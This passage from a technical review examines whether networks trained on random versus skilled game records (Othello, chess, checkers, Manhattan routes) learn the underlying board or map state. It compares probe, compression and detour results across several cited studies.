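The colour-swap symmetry fits what Nanda and colleagues found in the Othello network trained on random games. At the best layer, linear probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly as "mine", "yours" or "empty", but only about 75 per cent as "black", "white" or "empty". Some attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves, attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

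The symmetry permits this encoding but does not require it, since a network could store the absolute colours together with the player to move and predict just as well. Two-layer probes also recovered the absolute colours from the Othello network with up to 98.7 per cent accuracy. This is possible because "mine", "yours" and whose turn it is together determine which discs are black. But no set of games can show that the player who moves first has the black discs, because games in which White started from the colour-swapped board would produce identical records.

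### Moves that skilled players never make

On the line of five positions, the expert who never slips plays only one of the three tokens at each position. Even a learner who knew there were five positions could not tell from these games whether each of the other two tokens was legal there. The legality of ten moves is therefore unknown, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of rules fit the expert's games equally well.

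The problem is worse for positions that skilled players never reach, because their games provide no direct evidence about any move there. This is one reason to test chess networks from unfamiliar positions.

If the expert sometimes slips, unlimited games do determine the rules, but collecting enough evidence can take a long time. Suppose a learner wants to establish that "left" is illegal at position 1, and that the expert slips one time in ten. If "left" were legal there, the expert would play it on about 5 per cent of visits, so the learner would need to see 59 visits without a "left" before the probability of such a run under that assumption fell below 5 per cent. In one long game, this expert is at position 1 about once in 12,000 moves, so the learner would need about 700,000 moves. A random walker would play "left" on a third of visits if it were legal, so eight visits, or about 50 moves,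 would be enough. Most of the difference is due to how rarely the expert visits the position.

A learner can infer more about the hidden state if it assumes the players are skilled. Suppose a chess piece seems able to capture a queen without being recaptured, but strong players never make the capture. The capture is probably illegal, perhaps because it would expose the player's own king. A move's absence is much stronger evidence of a rule when the move looks good than when it looks terrible. But to use this evidence, the learner has to know which moves would be good, and it has to learn that from the same games.

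Assumptions about the rules can also help a learner. If it assumes that bishops move the same way on every square, it can apply what it learns from common positions to rare ones. Trained networks may well generalise like this. Such a learner may be right about positions that never occur in its games, but the probabilities of those games do not show that it is.

### Positions that random play rarely reaches

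With unlimited games, random play would eventually reach every legally reachable position and try every legal move. Real collections are finite, so random games will probably miss some positions that players reach only by working toward them over many moves.

In a hypothetical game on a ladder with 20 rungs, the player has three legal moves each turn. One climbs a rung, and the other two drop the player back to the bottom. On average, a random player needs about 5.2 billion moves to reach the top, and a player who climbs nine times in ten needs about 72. If a special rule applies only at the top, a small collection of skilled games will include examples of it, but even a very large collection of random games probably won't.

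This ladder is more extreme than any common board game, but chess has a milder version of the same problem. Random players seldom bring out their pieces, castle and keep the two sides level for 30 moves, so positions that are routine in strong games are rare in theirs.

An experiment with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, suggests that how the recorded moves were chosen can matter in practice. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small language model trained on records of random actions, then trained further by reward, solved 20.2 per cent of puzzles, compared with 59.8 per cent when the first stage used records of its own play. The experiment measured puzzle solving, not how well the model knew the hidden state. The records also showed the board. Every random action came with the same sentence about pushing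 the box to the target, which may have made those records less useful for training.

### A parallel in control engineering

Engineers face a similar problem when they try to learn how a system responds while a controller is running it. Suppose y(t) is the difference between a room's temperature and its target at time t, u(t) is the heating, and e(t) is a random disturbance. The room follows

y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + 0.5 u(t−1) + e(t).

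If a thermostat always sets u(t) = −y(t), this becomes y(t) = 0.4 y(t−1) + e(t). A room with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2 would follow the same equation, since 0.6 − 0.2 is also 0.4. The engineer can measure both the temperature and the heating, but cannot tell the two rooms apart from this thermostat's data, however much there is.

Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström work through the general form of this example in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (1976). They point out that switching between two controller settings helps, but knowing the controller's setting does not. If the thermostat sometimes sets u(t) = −0.2 y(t), the coefficient on y(t−1) is then 0.8 in one room and 0.56 in the other. Pelckmans shows in *System Identification, Lecture 8* (2010) that any two different settings are enough to determine both coefficients.

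Another remedy is to add an outside signal to the heating. The signal has to vary enough, a requirement engineers call persistent excitation. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) defines a signal as persistently exciting of order n if the matrix of average products of its last n values is positive definite, which means that no weighted sum of those values is always zero unless all the weights are zero. A constant signal fails at order 2, because the difference between successive values is always zero. Independent coin tosses, scored as +1 and −1, meet the condition at every order. The paper also proves that adding a probing signal of high enough order makes data gathered under feedback informative enough to identify a standard class of linear systems.

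In *Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification*, Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different predictors. They call data informative if they are enough to tell apart any two different predictors the model allows. In the heating example, the model is identifiable, but the data from a single thermostat setting are not informative.

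If an expert always plays the same move in a given position, the game records never show what would have happened after a different move, or whether the rules would have allowed it. Random play provides more of this information because it chooses among legal moves regardless of how good they are.

A system can sometimes still be identified under feedback. Gustavsson and colleagues show that standard methods give correct estimates in some feedback cases, and that the most informative input may include feedback. Prior knowledge can also help. An engineer who already knew the coefficient 0.9 could work out the 0.5 from a single thermostat setting. Gevers and colleagues add that a system's own noise can provide enough variation if the controller is complex enough. By analogy, skilled play may still be informative, especially if the players vary their choices or the learner already knows some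 of the rules.

The parallel is limited because these results concern linear systems. The same two coefficients describe the model room at every temperature, so small variations around the target are enough to learn how the room behaves far from it. A game can have rules that apply only in positions that are hard to reach. To reveal those rules, players must reach those positions and vary their moves. Consistent expert play may not do both, and a practical number of random games may not either. Skilled players who occasionally made a random legal move on purpose would do both. On the ladder, they could climb to the top in a reasonable time and then test which moves were legal there.

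### When two networks must agree

Even if the games determine a set of probabilities, different networks could represent those probabilities differently. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a theorem about how different the representations can be. It applies to networks that turn the input x into a final vector f(x), give each possible output y a vector g(y), and calculate

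p(y|x) = e^(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ e^(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Most next-move predictors have this form, with x as the moves so far and y as the next move.

Suppose two such networks have M-dimensional final vectors, f(x) and f′(x), and give the same probabilities for every input x. If a diversity condition holds, there is an invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x) for every x. The condition requires M pairs of possible outputs whose difference vectors, g(y₁) − g(y₂), are linearly independent in each network, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs.

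The proof uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, which in each network equals f(x)·[g(y₁) − g(y₂)]. Both networks give the same probabilities, so this value is also the same in both. M independent pairs give M equations, which are enough to calculate one network's final vector from the other's.

The theorem does not show that either representation equals the true state. In the example of the random walker on the line of five positions, the formula can match the probabilities exactly if each illegal token has a probability of 0.001. With three tokens and two-dimensional vectors, the diversity condition can hold. One exact network could use ln[p(left)/p(stay)] and ln[p(right)/p(stay)] as the coordinates of its final vector, which would put position 1 at (−6.2, 0), position 5 at (0, −6.2), and positions 2, 3 and 4 all at (0, 0). Every other exact network that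 satisfies the condition has a linear transformation of these vectors, so positions 2, 3 and 4 still share a single point, and the final vector does not show which of them the walker occupies.

The Othello network cannot satisfy the condition, because its 60 tokens allow at most 59 independent differences and its vectors have 512 dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to such cases and proves that equal predictions fix, up to a linear map, only the part of the final vector that affects the predictions. The rest can vary arbitrarily between networks. In the Othello network, this leaves at least 453 dimensions undetermined. The theorem also concerns only the final vector, so it doesn't explain why probes find the board in earlier layers.

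Marconato and colleagues note that networks of this form cannot exactly match data in which some sequences never occur. The networks can therefore only approximate the zero probabilities of illegal moves, and approximate agreement is a much weaker condition than exact agreement. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of networks with nearly the same predictions but very different representations.

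The theorem also requires both networks to give the same probabilities. A network trained on random games and one trained on skilled games learn to match different probabilities, so the theorem gives no reason to expect their final vectors to agree, even up to a linear map.

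## Othello, checkers and city routes: what trained models learned

In most experiments, networks trained on random games learn the state better than networks trained on skilled games. But there were usually far more random games, and some of the tests would give even a perfect predictor of skilled play a low score. Results are more mixed in the few studies that used equal numbers of games or put the networks trained on skilled games at less of a disadvantage.

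### The first comparison in Othello

Li and colleagues trained the same eight-layer transformer separately on two sets of games. The first had about 112,000 championship games, which were 80 per cent of the games in two online collections, one of 7,605 and the other of 132,921. The second had 20 million randomly played games.

| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
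| Training games | none | 112,000 | 20 million |
| Top prediction illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Best linear probe, squares misread | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Best two-layer probe, squares misread | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Of the board's 64 squares, the best probe misclassified about 16 in the untrained network, six in the championship network and one in the network trained on random games. The championship network had therefore learned a good deal about the board, but less than the network trained on random games.

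Memorised games can't explain why random training succeeded. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every random game that began with it, which cut out a quarter of the game tree. They then trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The random set was nearly 180 times larger than the championship set. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the small number of human games caused the championship network's poor results. Later work on Othello did little to settle this. Nanda and colleagues, for example, fitted their much more accurate linear probes only to the network trained on random games.

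### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues tested the same two Othello networks without looking at their activations. They based their scores on which continuations a network accepts, meaning those in which it gives every move a probability above 1 per cent.

The compression score tests a network on pairs of different histories that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both histories, so a network that tracks the state should accept the same ones. Vafa and colleagues generate 30 continuations from the network after the first history, using only moves it accepts, and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The pair scores 1 if the network accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise.

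The distinction scores apply to pairs of histories that lead to different states. Distinction recall is the boundary recall described earlier, averaged over many pairs of states. Distinction precision takes the continuations that the network accepts after only one of the two histories and measures the share that the rules also allow after only that one.

| Othello network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
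|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score is strict because a pair must pass all 30 continuations. If each continuation has an independent one-in-six chance of failing, a pair passes less than half a per cent of the time, and the score rounds to 0.00. The championship network and the untrained network therefore have the same score, although the championship network usually predicts legal moves and the untrained network almost never does.

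The choice of test positions also favours the network trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and used boards that appeared in at least two of the games. Random games diverge so quickly that nearly all of these boards must come from the first few moves, and many of those openings would be rare or absent in championship play.

### Forced detours in Othello

Vafa and colleagues also generated games from each network by playing its top prediction at each turn, sometimes replacing that move with another legal one. They then counted the games in which every move was legal.

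Both networks completed every game legally when none of their moves were replaced. When random legal moves replaced 10 per cent of their choices, the championship network completed 5 per cent of its games legally, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on random games. When the replacement was the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, the figures were 1 per cent for the championship network and 99 per cent for the other.

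Even a single detour often kept the championship network from completing a game. If 1 per cent of choices are replaced with detours, about 55 per cent of 60-move games contain none. The network completed 66 per cent of games at this rate, so it must have completed only about a quarter of those with at least one detour.

The perfect record without detours is surprising for a network whose top prediction is illegal 5.17 per cent of the time in real games. If errors were spread evenly, only about 4 per cent of 60-move games would have none. The network probably does better in its own games because its top predictions keep them close to common lines of play. A detour moves the game off those lines, and the network then has to rely on what it has learned about the board.

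### Routes through Manhattan

The same paper contains a larger experiment with city routes. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A record lists the origin, the destination, the direction of each move and an end token, in that order. The end token is legal only at the destination, so the state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

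They generated three kinds of route. Shortest paths connect the start and end points of real taxi rides. Noisy shortest paths connect the same points after one of 50 sets of random delays has slowed some streets. Random walks start at any intersection with equal probability and choose among the available streets at random. For each kind they trained a small and a large transformer, and analysed the one that predicted unseen routes better.

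| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 30.6 million | 90.6 million |
| Network parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top prediction legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
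| Legal routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Legal routes, 1% random detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Legal routes, 10% random detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Legal routes, 50% random detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Legal routes, 75% random detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest possible route for 97 per cent of the pairs of points it had not seen in training. But after one or two forced turns, its routes often included streets that do not exist.

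The random walks differ slightly from random legal play as defined here, because each record begins with the destination, which for a random walk is the place where it happened to stop. Given the destination, the legal turns are no longer equally likely. For example, no walk has more than about 100 moves, so late in a long walk a turn that leads too far from the destination becomes impossible. An exact predictor of these walks must therefore use the destination's location, as a predictor of shortest paths does.

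The random-walk network still failed the compression test half the time, but a low error rate could produce this result. A pair fails if any of its 30 continuations fails, so a 2.3 per cent chance of failure on each continuation is enough to fail half of the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues used continuations of only one move, the same network had a perfect compression score.

### Whether the amount of data explains the gap

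The random-walk network was trained on 31 times as many routes as the shortest-path network and had 17 times as many parameters. The noisy shortest paths help separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the kind of route.

The noisy set had ten times as many routes as the plain shortest-path set, and the network trained on it was larger. That network's distinction scores were only slightly higher, its compression score was lower, and it handled detours no better. A larger set of skilled routes and a larger network were therefore not enough to close the gap.

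The comparison with random walks is also fairer than the number of routes suggests. Both networks had 1.5 billion parameters. The set of noisy shortest paths had a third as many routes as the set of random walks, but Vafa and colleagues went through it five times and through the random walks only once. The network trained on noisy shortest paths therefore processed about 8.4 billion tokens, while the one trained on random walks processed 4.7 billion. Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain why the noisy-path network had a distinction recall of 0.24 and the random-walk network 1.00.

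Variety is harder to rule out as an explanation. The noisy routes connect the same taxi pick-up and drop-off points as the plain ones, so having ten times as many routes doesn't mean covering ten times as much of the city. Random walks start everywhere equally often and take every street from every intersection. The tests also choose intersections and destinations uniformly, so they resemble the random walks more than the taxi rides. Wide coverage is part of what makes random play informative, but skilled drivers' routes could also provide it if their starting points and destinations were chosen uniformly. The experiment doesn't show how well a network trained on such routes would do.

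### The 1 per cent threshold

A skilled player may choose a particular legal move less than 1 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor of that player gives the move the same low probability, which the scores treat as a prediction that the move is illegal.

Suppose the expert on the line of five positions, who goes right whenever that is legal and otherwise goes left, instead picks one of the other legal moves at random one time in a hundred. "Left, left" is legal from position 3 but not from position 2. A perfect predictor gives "left" a probability of 0.5 per cent at position 3, so it fails to accept this continuation, which lowers its recall. Its precision is also low, because it accepts "left" at position 5, where going right is illegal and the expert nearly always goes left, but rejects it at position 4, where the expert hardly ever goes left, although the move is legal at both. The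 predictor therefore does badly on both distinction scores even though it uses the exact position at every step.

The compression score is less exposed to this objection. If a player's choices depend only on the state, a perfect predictor gives the same probabilities after any two histories that lead to it, and passes at any threshold. But the history can help predict skilled play even when the state is known. In the noisy routes, a driver who has detoured around an avenue has revealed that it is probably slow, which also affects later turns. In Othello, earlier moves are evidence of how strong the players are. A move could then have a probability of 1.2 per cent after one history and 0.8 per cent after another that leads to the same state, and a perfect predictor would fail at a threshold of 1 per cent.

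With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the predictor of the expert who slips would distinguish position 3 from position 2, because it would accept "left, left" only from position 3. Vafa and colleagues tried several thresholds on the Manhattan networks, using smaller samples. Lowering the threshold from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent raised the distinction recall of the shortest-path network only from 0.18 to 0.29, and that of the noisy one from 0.26 to 0.34. The random-walk network stayed near 1. At one in a million, the shortest-path networks did no better on recall, and even the random-walk network fell to 0.11, because it gave many illegal turns a probability above that threshold. They also tried accepting only a network's few highest-ranked moves, and the random-walk network still did best overall.

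These checks are evidence against the idea that the shortest-path networks rank rarely used legal turns clearly above illegal ones, but they do not fully answer the objection. A driver who always takes the shortest path never makes any other turn, so a perfect predictor gives a legal wrong turn and an impossible one the same probability, zero, and no threshold can separate them. Vafa and colleagues report no such checks for Othello, where a lower threshold might matter more because human players occasionally make bad moves.

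Several results do not depend on the threshold at all:

- Li and colleagues' probes read the board directly from the activations.
- The rate of illegal top predictions is also unaffected, since the likeliest move of a real player is always legal. A perfect predictor of championship games would have a rate of zero, so 5.17 per cent is a real failure.
- The Manhattan probes found the current intersection 91 and 92 per cent of the time in the two shortest-path networks, against 99 per cent for random walks. This gap is far smaller than the one in the distinction scores.
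- The detour tests use only the top prediction.

The detour results are the most striking of these, but they test the networks on routes unlike the original ones. After a wrong turn, the record no longer resembles any shortest path, so a predictor could be perfect on shortest paths and still output anything from that point on. The failures show that these networks did not learn a map they could use in unfamiliar situations, but not that a network could predict the original routes without one. In fact, the probes suggest that the networks usually kept track of where they were on ordinary routes.

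### A map behind the failed tests

Failing these tests doesn't prove that a network lacks a map, either. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) analysed the Manhattan network trained on random walks, which had failed half of the compression tests. They could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy from the activations at one layer. Probes given an intersection and a legal move also identified the next intersection in 89.2 per cent of cases, counting only intersections that the probes had not seen in training.

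The network used this information. When the researchers altered its activations to place the taxi next to the destination, its next move led there in at least one test for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test. They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. Removing it left the moves legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach, which is consistent with the point that an exact predictor of these walks needs more than the street map.

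Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to the way the network stores the map. Its representations of more than 4,500 intersections overlap because 90 per cent of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions of its activations. On unusual routes, the signal for the true intersection weakens and another intersection's representation can become stronger. The network may then predict a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations, so many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn. The inductive bias probe found the same tendency towards the next-token partition in Othello networks, but the map network also distinguishes individual intersections.

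Their results change what the compression score means. They examined 146 pairs of histories that led to the same intersection with the same destination. The network failed the compression test on 94 pairs, yet its activations gave the correct intersection after both histories in all 146. The failures came later, during long and unlikely continuations. When the researchers kept the same histories but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network still located the taxi correctly at the end of almost every history.

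The detours have a similar effect. Repeatedly forcing the network's least likely legal move keeps the taxi far from its destination late in the route, which almost never happens in the training walks. Strengthening the signal for the true position made illegal moves less likely. This explanation may or may not apply to the networks trained on shortest paths, which broke down after far fewer detours.

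### Equal numbers of Othello games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on varying numbers of games from Li and colleagues' two sets. The table gives the seven models' average rate of illegal top predictions when they were not pretrained on text.

| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27.8% | 53.6% |
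| 20,000 | 14.7% | 31.2% |
| about 113,000 | 4.8% | not tested |
| 200,000 | not tested | 17.1% |
| 2 million | not tested | 10.3% |
| about 24 million | not tested | under 0.1% |

With 20,000 training games, all seven models made fewer illegal predictions after training on championship games than on random ones, whether or not they had first learned from text. The full championship set also led to fewer errors than 2 million random games, a set nearly 18 times as large. Random games led to fewer errors only when the models trained on the full set of about 24 million. When models trained on 20,000 games had to produce two moves in a row, the average error rate was 29.8 per cent for championship games and 68.4 per cent for random ones.

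These results make Li and colleagues' error rates of 0.01 per cent for random games and 5.17 per cent for championship games much weaker evidence about the effect of the kind of play. With the same number of games, the championship set led to more legal predictions, so the kind of play can't explain the random network's lower error rate in the original experiment.

These results don't show that models learn more about the board from championship games, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on unseen games from the same dataset as its training games. Championship games share many openings and common replies, so a model can often predict a legal move by continuing a familiar line, while random games soon lead to boards unlike any in the training set. A fair test of how well the models track the board would use the same positions for all of them and also probe their activations.

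After training models on 20,000 games, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to another's and measured how closely the results matched. Across seven pairs of models, the average cosine similarity, which is 100 per cent for vectors that point the same way, was 82 per cent for both skilled and random games. This similarity doesn't measure how much of the board the models' representations contain.

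### Random walks and shortest paths on small grids

An experiment with small grids supports the original claim when the number of training examples is equal. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of transformer on either a million random walks or a million shortest-path problems. Each example used a new 4×4 grid with randomly named squares, so the network had to work out the layout from the walk itself.

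One network learned to predict the next step of 120-step random walks. The other was given a walk that visited every square once and had to produce a shortest path between two of the squares. The random-walk network predicted legal steps 98.3 per cent of the time on larger, 5×5 grids, and a linear probe could recover the coordinates of the squares from its activations (R² of about 0.93). The shortest-path network solved every problem like those in training, but only 3.6 per cent of the 5×5 problems that required crossing the grid from one edge to the other.

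Baumgartner and colleagues then erased the activations for all the past direction words at the input to one layer at a time. Erasing them at the eighth layer or later did not affect the random-walk network's ability to complete loops of four or more steps, so by then it had already combined the directions into a position. The shortest-path network depended on the direction words through all 12 layers.

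The network trained on random walks also learned to go back the way it came, which is always legal on a grid. It favoured this move when it had seen only two or three steps, and its accuracy was then 100 per cent. Accuracy fell to 71 per cent at around 11 steps and recovered to more than 96 per cent after 30, as the network came to rely on the map instead.

The networks had the same number of examples but different amounts of training. The shortest-path network received a loss only for the path it produced, about four squares on average, and not for the walk it read first. Even with 12 passes through the data instead of two, it had to predict only about a fifth as many steps. The tasks also differed, since one network had to continue a walk and the other had to plan a route. Another network started as the shortest-path network and then trained with random walks in place of the complete ones.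 It handled new grids better but still relied on the direction words, so reading random walks without having to predict them was not enough for it to develop the map-like solution.

### Checkers

*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) trained two eight-layer transformers on checkers, one on 22,607 human games and the other on 16 million random games. Only the network trained on human games learned to play legally. Both networks read and predicted the written moves one character at a time, so "10-15" takes five predictions.

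After 600,000 training steps, the network trained on human games generated 100 fully legal games, with about 4,800 legal moves in total. The network trained on random games produced only around 100 legal moves. Yet linear probes did about equally well on both networks. Their best accuracy in classifying the 32 playable squares was 86.6 per cent for human games and 87.2 per cent for random ones, compared with 75.7 per cent for an untrained network.

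This contradicts the pattern in Othello, since random games gave no clear advantage in representing the board even though there were about 700 times as many of them. But the training of both networks had weaknesses. Joshi and colleagues found training on random games less stable and could not get that network to generate legal games, so the result may reflect a failure of training rather than a property of random play. The network trained on human games went through its small set of games more than 2,000 times, so it may have memorized long stretches and produced legal games by copying them.

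### Learning what moves do from expert records

*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in Four Rooms, a small grid divided into four rooms. A network is given an image of the current state and a command to go forward, turn left or turn right, and it has to predict the next image. When the training data comes from an expert that almost always takes the best action, the command adds little information, because the image alone nearly always reveals what the expert will do.

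A network trained on 150 expert trajectories predicted the result of the expert's usual action, whatever the command. An identical network trained on 300,000 trajectories from the same source correctly predicted the effect of almost every action in every state. The experts' choices were slightly random, so the larger set contained enough unusual actions to learn from.

Bateman and colleagues also prove that using the command can't reduce a network's average prediction error by more than the mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If each action leads to a different state, the mutual information equals the entropy of the player's choice. This is 1.58 bits for three equally likely actions, but only 0.16 bits for an expert who takes one action 98 per cent of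 the time and each of the others 1 per cent.

The penalty for a legality error is similarly small when experts avoid the moves concerned. The bound limits the average gain on the actions a given player takes. This helps explain why 300,000 trajectories were necessary, though the result with that many confirms that a network can still learn the effects of rare actions.

The parallel with game records is limited because this network is given the current state and predicts the effect of a move. It doesn't have to reconstruct a hidden state from earlier moves, so the experiment tests how well it learns the rules. Random actions produced the most accurate networks for a given amount of data. Much of their advantage came from starting each trajectory in a random state. When every trajectory began in the same place, random actions did much worse because they seldom reached distant parts of the grid.

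## Chess: large collections of skilled games against random games

The small number of championship games limits comparisons in Othello. Chess doesn't have this problem, because billions of human games are available online. Researchers can train one network on millions of human games and another on a similar number of random ones.

### Networks trained on 16 million human games

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* tested in 2024 whether a network could learn the board from a larger collection of skilled games. Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, about 120 times as many as in the larger collection of human Othello games. The networks read and predicted chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal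 moves 99.8 per cent of the time. It wasn't replaying memorised games, since by the tenth turn all 100 games in a random sample had reached move sequences that were not in the training set.

Linear probes of this network correctly classified 99.6 per cent of squares as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece in either colour. On an untrained network, they classified 74.7 per cent correctly. In the Othello network trained on championship games, even the best two-layer probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares.

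To check whether the network also used this information, Karvonen took 5,000 positions, erased the piece that the network was about to move from the activations, and sampled five new moves in each. Of these moves, 92 per cent were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 40.5 per cent when the activations were not edited. The edit was crude and also made some other pieces less distinct in the activations.

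The network had also learned to estimate the players' strength, which is measured by Elo ratings that rise when players win and fall when they lose. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

This estimate of player skill helps explain why the network did much worse after random opening moves. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program, its win rate was 69.6 per cent from the normal starting position (counting a draw as half a win), but 16.7 per cent when the game began with 20 random moves. People whose games begin like that are usually weak players, so a good predictor of human games should predict weak moves, even if it can play better ones. The strength probe classified 99.4 per cent of the games with random openings as low-skill. Karvonen then took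 the average difference in activations between strong and weak players' games and added it to the network's activations, which raised the win rate after random openings to 43.2 per cent. From the normal start, the same change raised the win rate only to 72.3 per cent.

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen notes that this edit restores only about half of the lost performance. The rest could be due to poor generalisation or to the crudeness of the edit. Either way, a drop in playing strength after random moves is weak evidence that a network has lost track of the board.

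These experiments show that a network can learn the state of the chess board from enough skilled games. Karvonen didn't train a network on random games, so we can't tell from these experiments whether it would have learned more from those.

### Playing against opponents that provoke errors

Balogh and Jelasity made that comparison with six collections of games. Three contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from a database called Millionbase, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against programs of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The two largest random and human collections are similar in size, with 0.97 and 1.14 billion moves. (A move here is one player's turn.)

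The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 86 million parameters on each collection in four ways. The first was ordinary next-token prediction, where a token is a square and most moves take two tokens. The second replaced the move played with a target that covers all the legal moves. The target gives equal probability to every square with a piece that can move, then to every square that piece can reach. This differs slightly from random legal play. If only a king and a queen can move, and the king has one legal move and the queen has nine, the target gives the king's move a probability of 1/2 and each queen move 1/18, whereas random legal play gives each move 1/10. The other two ways each combined one of these objectives with training a linear probe to read the board, so that the network also learned to make the board readable.

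Each network then played Black in 1,000 games, always choosing the token it rated most likely. The first ten moves came from its own training games. After that, White chose legal moves in one of five ways. The network failed if it replied with an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The table gives the share of games failed by two networks trained with ordinary next-token prediction, one on the largest random collection and one on the largest human collection.

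| How White chose its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 11% |
| The network's own likeliest legal move | 17% | 29% |
| The network's least likely legal move | 52% | about 7% |
| The move that made the probe's reading of the board worst | 54% | about 6% |
| The move that made some illegal reply most likely | 97% | about 39% |

The network trained on human games did much better than the one trained on random games against four of the five opponents. This looks like a reversal of the Othello result, where the championship network failed in the detour tests and the network trained on random games hardly ever did. It is also hard to reconcile with the two chess networks' nearly equal performance on unseen games from their own collections, where 99.86 and 99.85 per cent of their moves were legal.

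### The length of the games

Much of the difference probably comes from the length of the games. The next table covers games against the random opponent. The "other" column is what remains after subtracting the illegal moves and false endings that Balogh and Jelasity list separately. The last column is the number of illegal moves divided by the network's average number of replies, which is half the number of moves after the opening.

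| Training games | Failed | Illegal move | False ending | Other | Moves after the opening | Illegal moves per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95% | 61% | 25% | 9% | 79 | 15 |
| 2 million random | 85% | 30% | 36% | 20% | 93 | 6.4 |
| 10 million random | 67% | 9% | 16% | 42% | 107 | 1.7 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 82% | 72% | 4% | 6% | 65 | 22 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 15% | 12% | 1% | 2% | 52 | 4.7 |
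| 16 million human | 11% | 5% | 2% | 3% | 50 | 1.9 |
| 16 million human, all legal moves as target | 91% | 15% | 2% | 75% | 132 | 2.3 |

Most of the "other" failures probably happened after move 150. Balogh and Jelasity removed longer games from the training sets and report that many of the networks suddenly became very unreliable beyond that point. The networks follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence. If no training game reaches a place, training never adjusts its vector to chess.

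A network that predicts good moves will usually checkmate a random opponent long before the limit at move 150. A network that predicts random moves has no tendency to finish the game, so it reaches the limit much more often. The two networks trained on the largest collections made illegal moves at almost the same rate, 1.7 and 1.9 per 1,000 replies. With 500,000 games of each kind, the network trained on random games had the lower rate, although it failed in more games. Measured per reply, the apparent reversal in illegal moves mostly disappears, though these rates are rough because errors probably become more common as a game goes on.

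False endings remain more common after random training, at 16 per cent of games compared with 2 per cent. The limit of 150 moves may partly explain these too. Random chess games are usually long. The 10,000 that Walker and Lyons generated for Chess-World-Model average 328 moves, while the random training games of Balogh and Jelasity average 97. Every game in their collection ends by move 150, so a model that predicted the collection exactly would have to predict an ending by then, whatever the position. Keeping only short games also makes moves that lead to an early finish slightly more common than in random legal play.

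The network trained on random games was better at recognising real endings. In 68 per cent of unseen games that ended in checkmate or stalemate, it predicted the end only after the final move, compared with 31 per cent for the network trained on human games and 25 per cent for the one trained on Stockfish games. About 70 per cent of the human games stop early, mostly because someone resigns, so the end of a record often doesn't reflect the rules. That doesn't explain the Stockfish result, because those games all end according to the rules.

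Resignations may also explain why the human-trained network did worse when White played the network's own most likely moves. Its failure rate against that opponent was 29 per cent, of which 21 percentage points were false endings and only 3 were illegal moves.

### One favourite move or many near-ties

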